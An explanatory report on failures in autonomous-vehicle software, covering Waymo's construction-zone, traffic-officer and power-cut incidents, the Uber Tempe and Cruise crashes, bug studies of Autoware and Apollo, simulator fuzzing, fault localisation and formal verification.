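In June Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. To address both possible causes, the remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a more suitable priority, and lowered the car's speed whenever it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made remote agents better able to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

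The improvements were not sufficient. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (a "traffic break") on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California freeways. A DMV spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

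Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, but it also stopped freeway service in its other US markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. It can still carry passengers on surface streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). In effect, the DMV answered that a lack of injuries so far isn't enough. It pointed out that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective action, and it will keep the ban until Waymo demonstrates a fix that works.

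Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes on 19 November, alongside a separate one over manual traffic control. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company attributes the problem to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it, and is still working on the remedy. This describes the outcome but not the cause, which could be the priority again, poor recognition, or something Waymo hadn't considered in June.

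The traffic break may be a different matter. Waymo's June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A patrol car weaving across an open freeway to slow the traffic doesn't obviously meet that condition. If Waymo had no other rule for traffic breaks, the error would be a missing requirement, but the car might instead have failed to recognise what the officers were doing. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published enough to show which happened.

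## System design errors, where working parts fail together

System design errors are easy to miss when engineers test parts one at a time, because each part can meet its own requirement while the car as a whole drives dangerously.

Ordinary safety work is poorly suited to catching system design errors. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) observe that carmakers tend to list hazards and reduce the risk of each in turn. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to examine how the risks from unrelated hazards affect each other. It also implicitly assumes that a car will be safe if it does exactly what its makers intended.

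Delays can build up across a system even when every stage runs on time. Suppose the five stages from sensing to control each run ten times a second, on separate clocks, and each takes 0.04 seconds, for a total of 0.2 seconds. A result that arrives just after the next stage has begun a cycle has to wait for the following cycle, so each of the four hand-offs can add as much as 0.1 seconds. The total delay can therefore reach 0.6 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 5.6 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds.

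Other interaction failures have less to do with timing. One part may discard information about an object that another part still needs. A fallback that is safe in most places, such as pulling over, may be dangerous where the car uses it. A whole fleet may depend on a mobile network or a team of remote staff that works well until every car needs it at once. Waymo's school-bus recall was also partly due to an interaction failure.

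### Searching for bad interactions on paper

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, to look for dangerous interactions between components before building the car. They start with the commands that pass between components and examine how each could cause harm even if nothing has broken. ISO 21448 suggests STPA as one way to find the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour.

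At the Technical University of Braunschweig, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, tried the method on a driverless car. They went through these steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Their loss was death or injury, and their hazard was a car that comes closer to a pedestrian than an appropriate minimum distance.
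2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, actuators, sensors and physical processes, with the commands and the feedback between them.
3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four prompts: the controller fails to give the command, gives it wrongly, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
4. Write a scenario for each unsafe command, for instance one in which a particular sensor sends the controller false data.
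5. List circumstances on the road that could set off the scenario. The researchers added this step themselves.

They found 14 unsafe commands for that one hazard. The prompts make engineers consider problems that a list of broken parts would leave out. The fourth prompt, for example, covers brakes that work perfectly but release too soon.

Analysts using STPA have to identify the hazards themselves at the start, though, and Graubohm and colleagues warn that if someone forgets a hazardous behaviour, the analysis will miss all its causes too. Their own example lists two behaviours that could endanger a pedestrian: the car doesn't brake to a standstill for someone in its lane, or it leaves its lane towards someone nearby. Neither clearly covers a car that has already stopped and then sets off with a person underneath it, as a Cruise robotaxi did seven months after the paper came out.

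Graubohm and colleagues also agree with earlier critics that STPA gives little guidance on drawing the control structure or deriving the scenarios. They left mistakes by remote operators out of their worked example, although they considered remote operation an important source of unsafe commands. The example shows that engineers can apply STPA to a driverless car, but they did not test whether it finds errors that other methods miss.

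### Why a run of misses matters more than the average

Recognition software makes small mistakes all the time, and later stages can usually compensate for them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe an object detector that misses an obstacle in a single frame. The car may fail to brake for a moment, then brake slightly harder and stop in time. If the misses continue as the car gets closer, no later braking can compensate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call such a series of misses a hazardous error sequence.

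Detectors with the same average miss rate can differ greatly in how often they lose an obstacle for a full second. Suppose two detectors run ten times a second and each miss a given obstacle in 10% of frames. The first detector's misses are independent. In the second, each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so the misses come in bursts that last ten frames on average. With an obstacle constantly in view, the first detector would lose it for a full second about once in 35 years, while the second would do so about every 26 seconds.

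The longest safe gap in detection depends on the rest of the car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose working backwards from the dangerous behaviour to the broadest set of component errors that would produce it. Suppose a car at 50 km/h should brake at a comfortable 3 m/s² for a stationary lorry. It needs 32 metres to stop, or 12 metres if it brakes hard at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car covers the 20-metre difference in about 1.4 seconds. If the detector loses the lorry just as comfortable braking should begin, and doesn't find it again within that time, the car will hit it.

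This lets engineers set a limit on how often the detector may lose an obstacle for 1.4 seconds during an approach, which is a much better requirement than "find 90% of obstacles". But the limit is only as reliable as the model behind it. On packed snow, where the car can brake at perhaps 2.5 m/s², it could not stop in time from the planned braking point even with a perfect detector.

In the best-documented crash of a self-driving car, a series of recognition errors led to bad predictions, and the planner applied its rules to those predictions.

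### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental ADS and a human operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system reported no sensor failures during the trip, and the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash.

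The NTSB's final report sets out what the system did with that detection. "Other" was Uber's label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None, not in the SUV's way | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
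| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
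| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The SUV slowed slightly before the end to turn right at the next junction, not because of the woman.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that type of object. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. With no history, it treated the woman as stationary. Once a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label had lasted long enough to build up a little history, it predicted that she would travel along her lane like traffic. For more than four seconds, the planner therefore received predictions that she was either stationary or moving away, neither of which called for braking.

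The classifier chose the best label for each moment, and a woman pushing a bicycle at night is hard to label. The rule about history also had some justification, because a new label can mean that the old track belonged to something else. Together, they meant that when the software relabeled her, it discarded the positions that showed where she was going. If it had kept them, even a prediction of constant speed and direction would probably have put her in the SUV's path.

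The system's treatment of pedestrians made this worse. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not consider jaywalkers, and that this was part of the reason the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The predictor could sometimes work out a path for someone crossing away from a crosswalk, but only if the system had continually labelled them as a pedestrian. On its own, the omission is a specification error, and it rested on a poor assumption. When the city later counted pedestrians on that 500-foot stretch for a day, it found 66, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

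The suppressed braking is the most notorious part of the design. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it held back the brakes for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the second began. Uber told the NTSB it had worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the system found after that second that it couldn't avoid the crash within its limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

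The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the suppression's effect. The SUV was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. If it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, because Uber limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 m/s³, and at that rate it took 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum allowed. Uber later raised this limit to 20 m/s³. If the SUV had braked immediately under the higher limit, with the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The one-second pause therefore mattered less than the slow build-up of braking, and both mattered less than the lost history. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was 74 metres away and could have stopped with ordinary braking of 2.7 m/s².

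The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but engineers had disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, to avoid conflicts between the two. According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module wasn't designed to choose between two sets of braking commands.

That left the operator to prevent the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until the last second. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

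Uber's changes addressed these interactions. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber removed the one-second pause and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash as well as to avoid one. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should have priority.

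Uber then ran its new software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the software classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because the data came from the old sensors, this is good evidence that better ones weren't needed. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe, because Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely, and the software contained other changes too. Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased, but only for driving at up to 25 mph, and the crash happened at around 40 mph.

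A more consistent classifier could have saved the woman even with the old rules, so perception was part of the failure. But perception will sometimes classify an unusual object inconsistently, and the rest of the system has to tolerate that.

### A bus that the software had already seen

The Cruise robotaxi that hit an articulated bus in March 2023 had almost the opposite fault to Uber's system, which discarded old information about an object. Cruise's system gave old information more weight than current sensor measurements.

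Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the software inferred the position of the bus's rear from the size of a normal bus. Koopman and Widen say that it detected both halves of the bus but tracked the front and ignored the back. Cruise's public explanation in April 2023 was closer to theirs. The company said that the software recognized that the bus could bend, but that the rear section blocked the front section from view as the bus pulled out of a stop. The software kept predicting the path of the unseen front, assumed that the rear would follow, and braked too late for the rear directly ahead.

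Rejecting a correct measurement sounds absurd, but tracking software does it for a good reason. It usually predicts where an object should be and compares this with each new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. If the two are too far apart, most trackers assume that the measurement belongs to something else and ignore it. This stops a snowflake or a stray reflection from moving a lorry several metres to the left. Suppose the software predicts the rear of the bus 12 metres ahead, give or take 0.5 metres, and lidar places it at 7 metres, give or take 0.1. The gap is nearly ten times the expected error, so the tracker discards the lidar reading, and it can do the same on the next frame and the one after that. (Cruise did not publish its tracker, so this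 is only how such an error could arise.)

A common safeguard is to monitor the rejected measurements. If they stay consistent with one another for several frames, the prediction is probably wrong, and the software should start again from those measurements.

The accounts suggest different lessons. If the model had the wrong dimensions, Cruise needed to keep its knowledge of buses up to date, as Cummings recommends. If the software let a prediction about an unseen object override the detection of a visible one, training it on more types of bus would not have fixed the problem. Cruise updated the software within two days and recalled 300 vehicles. That speed is more consistent with a changed rule than with a newly trained model, though it doesn't prove the rule was at fault. Better sensors would not have prevented the crash on either account, since the lidar had already found the bus.

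### Losing sight of a police officer

On 8 May 2026 an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which retells the company's recall filing, cross traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

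A federal crash report copied by Platform Aeronaut probably describes the same event, although the day is redacted. It places the crash in Austin, Texas, at about 10 a.m., while police officers were directing traffic, and lists a speed of 8 mph and no reported injuries. According to the report, the Waymo stopped and "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection", with no mention of a hidden officer. The Straits Times carries Waymo's statement that the officer was temporarily obstructed, so AutoSpies is not the only source for that detail.

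Each stage could have worked correctly here. The recognition stage detected the officer and identified the signal correctly. When the officer was hidden, it stopped reporting one, which was accurate. The planning stage then had a clear junction and no current instruction to wait. The system seems to have lacked a part that kept the instruction in force after the officer went out of view.

In the notation used earlier for the school-bus rule, the car needs something like this:

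G( officer_signals_stop → (hold W release) )

Here "hold" means that the car stays where it is, and "release" has to be an event that the car observes, such as the officer waving it on. Losing sight of the officer doesn't count. But with this formula, if the officer walks away while a lorry blocks the car's view, the car will never observe a release and may wait indefinitely. The makers have to add a time limit, a way to work out that the officer has left, or a way to ask remote assistance.

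Better sensors alone would probably not have prevented this crash. A higher camera might have kept the officer in view a little longer, but no camera or lidar can see through a lorry. A human driver remembers being told to stop even after losing sight of the officer.

AutoSpies reports that Waymo only began updating the fleet in mid-September, four months after the crash. Waymo finished on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall, according to The Straits Times. The update makes the cars respond better to manual commands, but the company's statement doesn't describe the new rule. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, as with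 the closed-lane recall.

### Pulling over with a person under the car

A driverless car that can't continue needs a fallback state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. They usually choose between stopping in the lane and pulling over.

Stopping is not always safe. Cummings recounts in IEEE Spectrum that in June 2022 a Cruise car began a left turn, predicted that an oncoming car would also turn, and stopped in the middle of the junction. The other car was going too fast to turn and hit it, injuring people in both cars. A stopped car can also block a street for hours. Koopman and Widen cite San Francisco's initial report of at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, and the fire department's later count of 74. A car that stops to lower its own risk of a crash may hold up a fire engine, so pulling over after a minor bump seems considerate.

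On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but it struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise said in its recall filing that the collision detection software had classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision and to stay where it was after a frontal one. The pull-over function therefore worked as designed, but in response to the wrong type of collision. Koopman and Widen add that the car had lost track of the woman after it stopped. A sensible rule would have kept the car still if the software had either classified the impact correctly or kept a record of a pedestrian who was just in front of the bumper and had not been seen to leave.

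Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that a side camera had the woman's lower legs in view throughout. The system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A sensor under the car would have been an improvement, and this is the strongest case for better sensing, but a new sensor helps only if its signal can cancel the pull-over. The existing sensors would have been enough if the car had followed a rule not to move after hitting a person until it had established where they were.

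According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise tried to present the event as a freak accident that nobody could have foreseen. They found it "highly problematic" to move a car without first locating the person it had just hit. The first impact was unusual, and they say only that the car could arguably have avoided it by driving more defensively. But it is well known that a pedestrian hit by a car can end up under it. Anyone applying STPA's prompts to the pull-over command would have had to ask when it would be wrong to give that command.

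In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the car would remain stopped after a crash of this kind. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would have one to ten such collisions a year. Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service, so no road evidence shows how well the change worked.

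### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions without working lights and in the streets leading to them, adding to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. It said afterwards that its cars treat them as four-way stops, as drivers are supposed to, and that they had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage caused a surge in these requests, the staff could not keep up, and some cars waited a long time for an answer.

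This can happen suddenly because the queue grows whenever questions arrive faster than agents can answer them. Waymo has not published its figures, so this example uses invented ones. If 20 agents each need 15 seconds to answer a question, together they can answer 80 a minute. On a normal day the fleet sends 30 a minute, and hardly any car waits. If the lights go out and the rate rises to 120, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and a new question takes five minutes to answer. A waiting car sends no further questions, which eventually limits the queue, but by then it is standing at a junction, where it can block other cars that may then need help too.

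Confirmation checks make an individual car safer, and an engineer who tested one car at a dark junction would have found nothing wrong, because the fault appears only when many cars request confirmation at once. Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment and would now adapt them to the size of its fleet.

The failure was also foreseeable. Many robotaxis had already been stranded after a concert overloaded the mobile network, even though the concert was not on the street where they got stuck. IEEE Spectrum described a traffic jam surrounding 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to the remote centre. In 2024, Koopman and Widen discussed the concert case and asked what would happen if a disaster cut communications or the power to traffic signals. They also argue that a car needs a safe response when an unexpected event suddenly pushes it outside its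 operational design domain. Suspending the service, as Waymo did, prevents new passengers from getting in but does not clear the cars already in the road.

Better sensors would have made little difference, because the cars detected that the lights were out, though more confident recognition might have reduced the number of requests they sent to agents. Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about the outage, so that they can proceed more decisively and with fewer checks at dark signals in a blacked-out district. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures. Hiring more agents would help too, but if a company staffed for the worst hour of the year, most of its agents would be idle on every other day.

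This remedy overlaps with the one for hidden police officers, because police often direct traffic by hand at the busiest junctions during a power cut. A car therefore has to go through dark signals decisively but also hold for an officer it can no longer see. If it holds too cautiously and asks for help, it joins the same queue for help as every other car in the district. A team that tests the new officer rule on one car at a time will not see this queue form.

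## Coding bugs in driving software

A coding bug can be as small as one wrong word.

Autoware, an open-source driving program that companies and universities use, once had a typical one. It kept two sets of signals, one from the car's own perception and one from an external source. When the perception data was too old, the program should have deleted it. In simplified form, the code did this instead:

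    if (age_of_perception_data > tolerance)
        clear(external_signals)

The second line should have cleared perception_signals but named a different variable, so the program kept the stale data and deleted the other set. Both names are valid, so the code compiled and ran without an error. The fix is one of 1,331 that Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) examined in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*.

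### A car with no width

*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes a bug in Autoware that is hard to spot in the code. The perception stage measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and the planner used that distance to decide whether the obstacle blocked the path. Neither stage allowed for the car's size, so when the car turned at a junction partly blocked by a stationary vehicle, the edge of its bumper hit the vehicle.

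Some illustrative numbers show why the turn matters. Suppose the middle of the rear axle follows a circle with a radius of 8 metres, the car is 1.9 metres wide, and its front bumper is 3.7 metres ahead of that axle. The outer front corner then follows a circle of radius

√((8 + 0.95)² + 3.7²) ≈ 9.7 m

The centre of the car, 1.4 metres ahead of the axle, follows a circle with a radius of about 8.1 metres. The corner therefore swings 1.6 metres outside the centre's path, compared with 0.95 metres on a straight road. Adding a fixed margin of 1.2 metres would fix the problem on straight roads but not in tight turns.

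In the simulated tests, the car hit the obstacle only when it stood between 14.6 and 15.26 metres from the car's starting position, a range of 66 centimetres. An engineer who placed the obstacle at 14 or 16 metres would probably have seen nothing wrong.

This counts as a coding bug only if the makers had written down where distances are measured from. If the documented point was the bumper, the perception code was wrong; if it was the centre, the planner was wrong. If they wrote nothing down, each programmer may have done what was asked, and the fault is a system design error.

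### What the bug studies counted

Garcia, Feng and colleagues made the first large count of these bugs in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020). They searched Autoware and Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, for accepted code changes up to mid-2019 with words such as "fix" or "error" in their titles or tags. Two people classified each change separately and then settled their differences. They counted 499 bugs, some more than once because they fitted several categories.

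Wrong algorithms caused 139 of the bugs (28%) and wrong configurations 136 (27%). More than half of the configuration errors stopped the software from building or installing, so they could never have reached a road. Planning had the most bugs of any component (135), followed by perception (83).

About 28% of the 499 bugs (140) directly affected driving, for instance the car's speed or its position in the lane. Ninety of those were in planning. Developers had explicitly labelled only five of the 499 (1%) as safety or security problems. That figure is surely too low, since a fault in speed control is a safety problem whatever its label. The 28% could also be too low, because another 53 bugs crashed the software, and it was rarely clear from the reports what a moving car would do then. If all of those were dangerous, the share would be about 39%.

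Chen and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, extended the count to November 2023 and classified the repairs. Changes to path planning made up 22.9% of the repair patterns they recorded. Fixes for data-flow errors, where a value goes to the wrong place or arrives in the wrong form, made up 13.6%, and changes to how modules fit together made up 6.5%.

These combined figures mostly describe Autoware, which supplied 993 of the 1,331 repairs. In Apollo, module integration came first instead, at 12.4%, and path planning was third at 9.2%. The researchers included only repairs that changed a single file, which made them easier to classify but left out many faults that cross modules. The true share of integration faults is therefore probably higher in both projects.

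The ranking is different for openpilot, another open-source project, whose driver-assistance software works with many ordinary car models. Tang and colleagues studied 235 of its bugs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that the largest group, at 31%, concerned the interface with those different cars, while 26% concerned planning and control. A robotaxi company that runs one or two types of vehicle would have far fewer of these interface bugs.

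None of these projects is a commercial robotaxi fleet, and comparable counts from the companies are missing. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025), a survey of developers, attributes the lack of information about how people build such systems to secrecy and the newness of the field. A commercial fleet probably has fewer installation errors, because its staff control the hardware. Its remaining bugs may be harder to find, since paid testers should have caught the easy ones before release. The projects' counts also record only what developers repaired, which depends on the parts of the code they were working on. Planning has around 50 sub-modules in each of the two projects, so it would have the highest count even if its code were no worse than the rest.

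### Reading the code

The easiest way to find a bug is to have a second programmer read the change before it is merged. A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing that a test on perception data clears something else. The bumper bug is harder to find this way because its two halves are in different modules, and a reviewer may see only one of them.

Static analysis automates part of the reading. A tool examines the source code without running it and follows values through the possible paths, looking for faults such as a variable used before it is set. It can also check units. If programmers declare distances as metres or feet instead of passing bare numbers, the mix-up from the winter taxi example, with a 40-metre threshold read as 40 feet, will not compile. But clearing the external signals is a legal operation, so a tool is unlikely to report it unless it can compare the code with what the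 programmer intended.

Garcia and colleagues found that about a quarter of the bugs they studied had causes that typically take 20 lines of code or fewer to repair, such as a wrong assignment or a missing condition. They thought existing tools could often locate and even repair these bugs. Faulty algorithms took 104 lines to repair on average, and the researchers expected automatic tools to struggle with them.

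### Fuzzing in a simulator

Fuzzing means generating a very large number of inputs automatically and watching for failures. Kim and colleagues found the bumper bug with a fuzzer called DriveFuzz, which runs a complete driving program inside CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its inputs are whole traffic scenes, and it works roughly like this:

1. Choose a map, a starting point and a destination.
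2. Add a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery patch to the scene.
3. Make several variants by changing such things as positions, speeds or the weather.
4. Run each variant and check every frame for a collision, a traffic violation (speeding, leaving the lane or running a red light), or a car that has stood still for 60 seconds without a legitimate reason.
5. If nothing has gone wrong, keep the variant with the worst driving and go back to step 2.

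The checks in step 4 are the test oracle, which decides whether the behaviour was right. For step 5, DriveFuzz gives each run a score:

score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c/d)

Here d is the smallest distance between the car and anyone else, and c is an adjustable weight. Suppose c is 1 and d is in metres. A run with three hard brakings that never comes closer than 2 metres to another vehicle scores −3.5. A run with one hard braking and a near miss at 20 centimetres scores −6, so DriveFuzz builds on the second run.

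Fuzzers for ordinary software are usually designed to increase code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have run. Kim and colleagues found that this works badly for driving software. Such software runs the same loops whatever the traffic is doing, so coverage soon stops rising while most situations are still untested.

DriveFuzz found 34 bugs, 33 of them new. Of the new bugs, 17 were in Autoware, three were in the CARLA simulator, and 13 were in Behavior Agent, a simpler driving program that comes with CARLA. Developers had confirmed ten by publication, none of them in Behavior Agent. Planning again had the most bugs, with 17 of the 30 new ones in the two driving programs.

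Not all of these are coding bugs in the narrow sense:

| What the car did | Cause | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign and never left | The planner treated the sign as a red light and waited for green | Coding bug |
| Hit vehicles while turning or changing lanes | To save computation, the planner checked for obstacles only in the car's own lane | Coding bug or design error |
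| Stopped for good near the bottom of a steep hill | The lidar picked up the flat road ahead, and the software took it for an obstacle | Perception limit |
| Made no attempt to avoid vehicles approaching from the side or behind | Nobody had implemented this | Specification error, if nobody had required it |

Kim and colleagues classified 22 of the 30 bugs as logic errors, six as missing features and two as bad configuration. Fuzzing found the missing features without anyone having written a requirement for them. The rule "do not collide" is general enough to expose many such gaps, but neither it nor any other check in DriveFuzz would detect a car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone.

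An earlier fuzzer, *AV-FUZZER* (2020), had found five types of safety violation in Apollo by varying the movements of other vehicles. Kim and colleagues argue that it would have missed 26 of their 34 bugs, since it controls only two other vehicles and checks only for collisions between vehicles. They reached this figure by reading AV-FUZZER's code and comparing it with the bugs their own tool had found, so the comparison isn't independent. The general point is still convincing, because a fuzzer that never makes the road slippery can't find bugs that occur only on slippery roads.

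DriveFuzz limits pedestrians to about 6 mph and excludes those who stand still and then dash in front of the car, so that the car isn't blamed for crashes it couldn't prevent. These limits are sensible for finding bugs, but they leave out almost exactly the case of the erratic child. The simulator, CARLA, also causes false alarms. In one run, the car hit a building because CARLA had not properly applied the steering commands.

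### Planting faults on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately insert an error and watch how the rest of the system responds. They might blank out a camera, delay a message by 0.2 seconds or change a speed from 10 to 100. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment that fed faulty data into the camera system and used the other sensors to detect it. The method mostly measures how well a car tolerates faults, and it finds a coding bug only when the bug is in the code that should have handled the inserted error.

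Engineers can also plant bugs to measure how well their tests find them. If a test suite catches 80 of 100 planted bugs and has found 40 real ones, a simple estimate is that there were 50 real bugs and ten remain. This assumes that real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful. A planted bug is usually one wrong line, while the bumper bug involved two modules and appeared only during a turn with an obstacle in a particular 66 centimetres. Catalogues of past bugs can help engineers plant more realistic ones, and Chen and colleagues suggest using theirs for this purpose.

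### Tracing a crash back to its cause

Shaw and colleagues found very little research on how to find the fault after a test fails. Their search, which ran to February 2025, returned 6,641 papers. They screened the 2,000 most relevant and kept 15, including the bug counts by Garcia and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues.

Driving software is hard to debug because it works in a loop. Each module may run thousands of times in one test, and every output changes what the sensors measure next. If the car drifts 10 centimetres to the left, all later camera images differ from those of a correct run, which makes it difficult to tell which output was the first bad one. Standard debugging tools compare the code that ran in passing and failing tests, but this is less useful for a car because much the same code runs in both.

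Researchers have therefore built tools that rerun the crash with changes. ROCAS, from 2024, first removes vehicles and other objects from the simulated scene to find which ones the crash depends on. It then changes both the scene and the driving software's internal values, and looks for the module whose output first differs from its output in a safe run. ACAV, also from 2024, starts with a long recording of an accident, discards the irrelevant frames, and checks the rest against safety rules to find the events that led to the crash.

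A newer approach uses language models to find the causes of failures. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of it on incidents from Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless trucks commercially. An investigation there often begins with a short report that the truck stopped, a time that may be off by minutes, and several gigabytes of recordings. The system locates the failure in the recording and condenses the data into a timeline. Several copies of a language model then analyse the timeline separately with different methods, and the system ranks an explanation higher if more than one copy reaches it. If the person who filed the report suggested a cause, only one copy receives the suggestion, because in early trials a single model tended to fixate on it.

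The system included the faulty file in its top three explanations for 10 of 12 past incidents, compared with 8 for a single model with the same tools. It cost about nine times as much, but still less than nine dollars per incident. Two experts who could compare the explanations with the actual repairs disagreed about their quality. One accepted at least one of the top three in nine cases, and the other in only four. Twelve incidents are too few to show that the system is better than the single model. But they involve software that drives commercial trucks, which makes them more relevant to a robotaxi company than most studies of open-source programs.

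### Proving a small part correct

Formal proof can cover every situation in a mathematical model of the program, including those that nobody has tested. A common method, model checking, explores all the states that the model can reach and checks that a stated property holds in each one. A decision that depends on ten yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which a computer can check instantly, but one that depends on 100 such facts has about 10³⁰. Model checkers can treat many states together, but large programs still have too many to check.

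In a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, the computer scientist Michael Fisher explained that he and his colleagues dealt with this by splitting the system into layers. The top layer is a small "rational agent", a set of explicit rules that makes the important choices and can give reasons for them. Separate modules below it handle sensing, control and route planning. The planner produces several options, and the agent chooses between them.

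In MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher explains that only the agent is formally verified because formal verification is resource-intensive and proof methods scale badly, even though the rules themselves stay fairly readable as their number grows. He hoped that a problem that might take 100,000 nodes in another kind of model could be expressed in 1,000 rules, or even 100.

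A taxi's agent might have a rule against choosing any plan that enters a closed lane, and a proof could show that it obeys this rule for every combination of inputs. Such a proof could also cover the logic behind some of the bugs that DriveFuzz found, such as waiting for a stop sign to turn green, but not the bumper bug. If the perception module reports the wrong distance and the planner marks a bad path as clear, the agent can follow all its rules and still choose the path that ends in a collision.

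Requirements that involve both timing and probability are harder to verify. Fisher's example was a robot that must have at least an 80% chance of answering a question within 30 seconds. Proving this requires a logic that handles both chance and time, and he said that combinations of logics are often difficult to deal with. In 2014 his group could verify an agent's decisions or verify probabilities, but was still working on doing both together. Most of the useful requirements for a car combine chance and time, since no maker can promise that a camera will always find a pedestrian within half a second.

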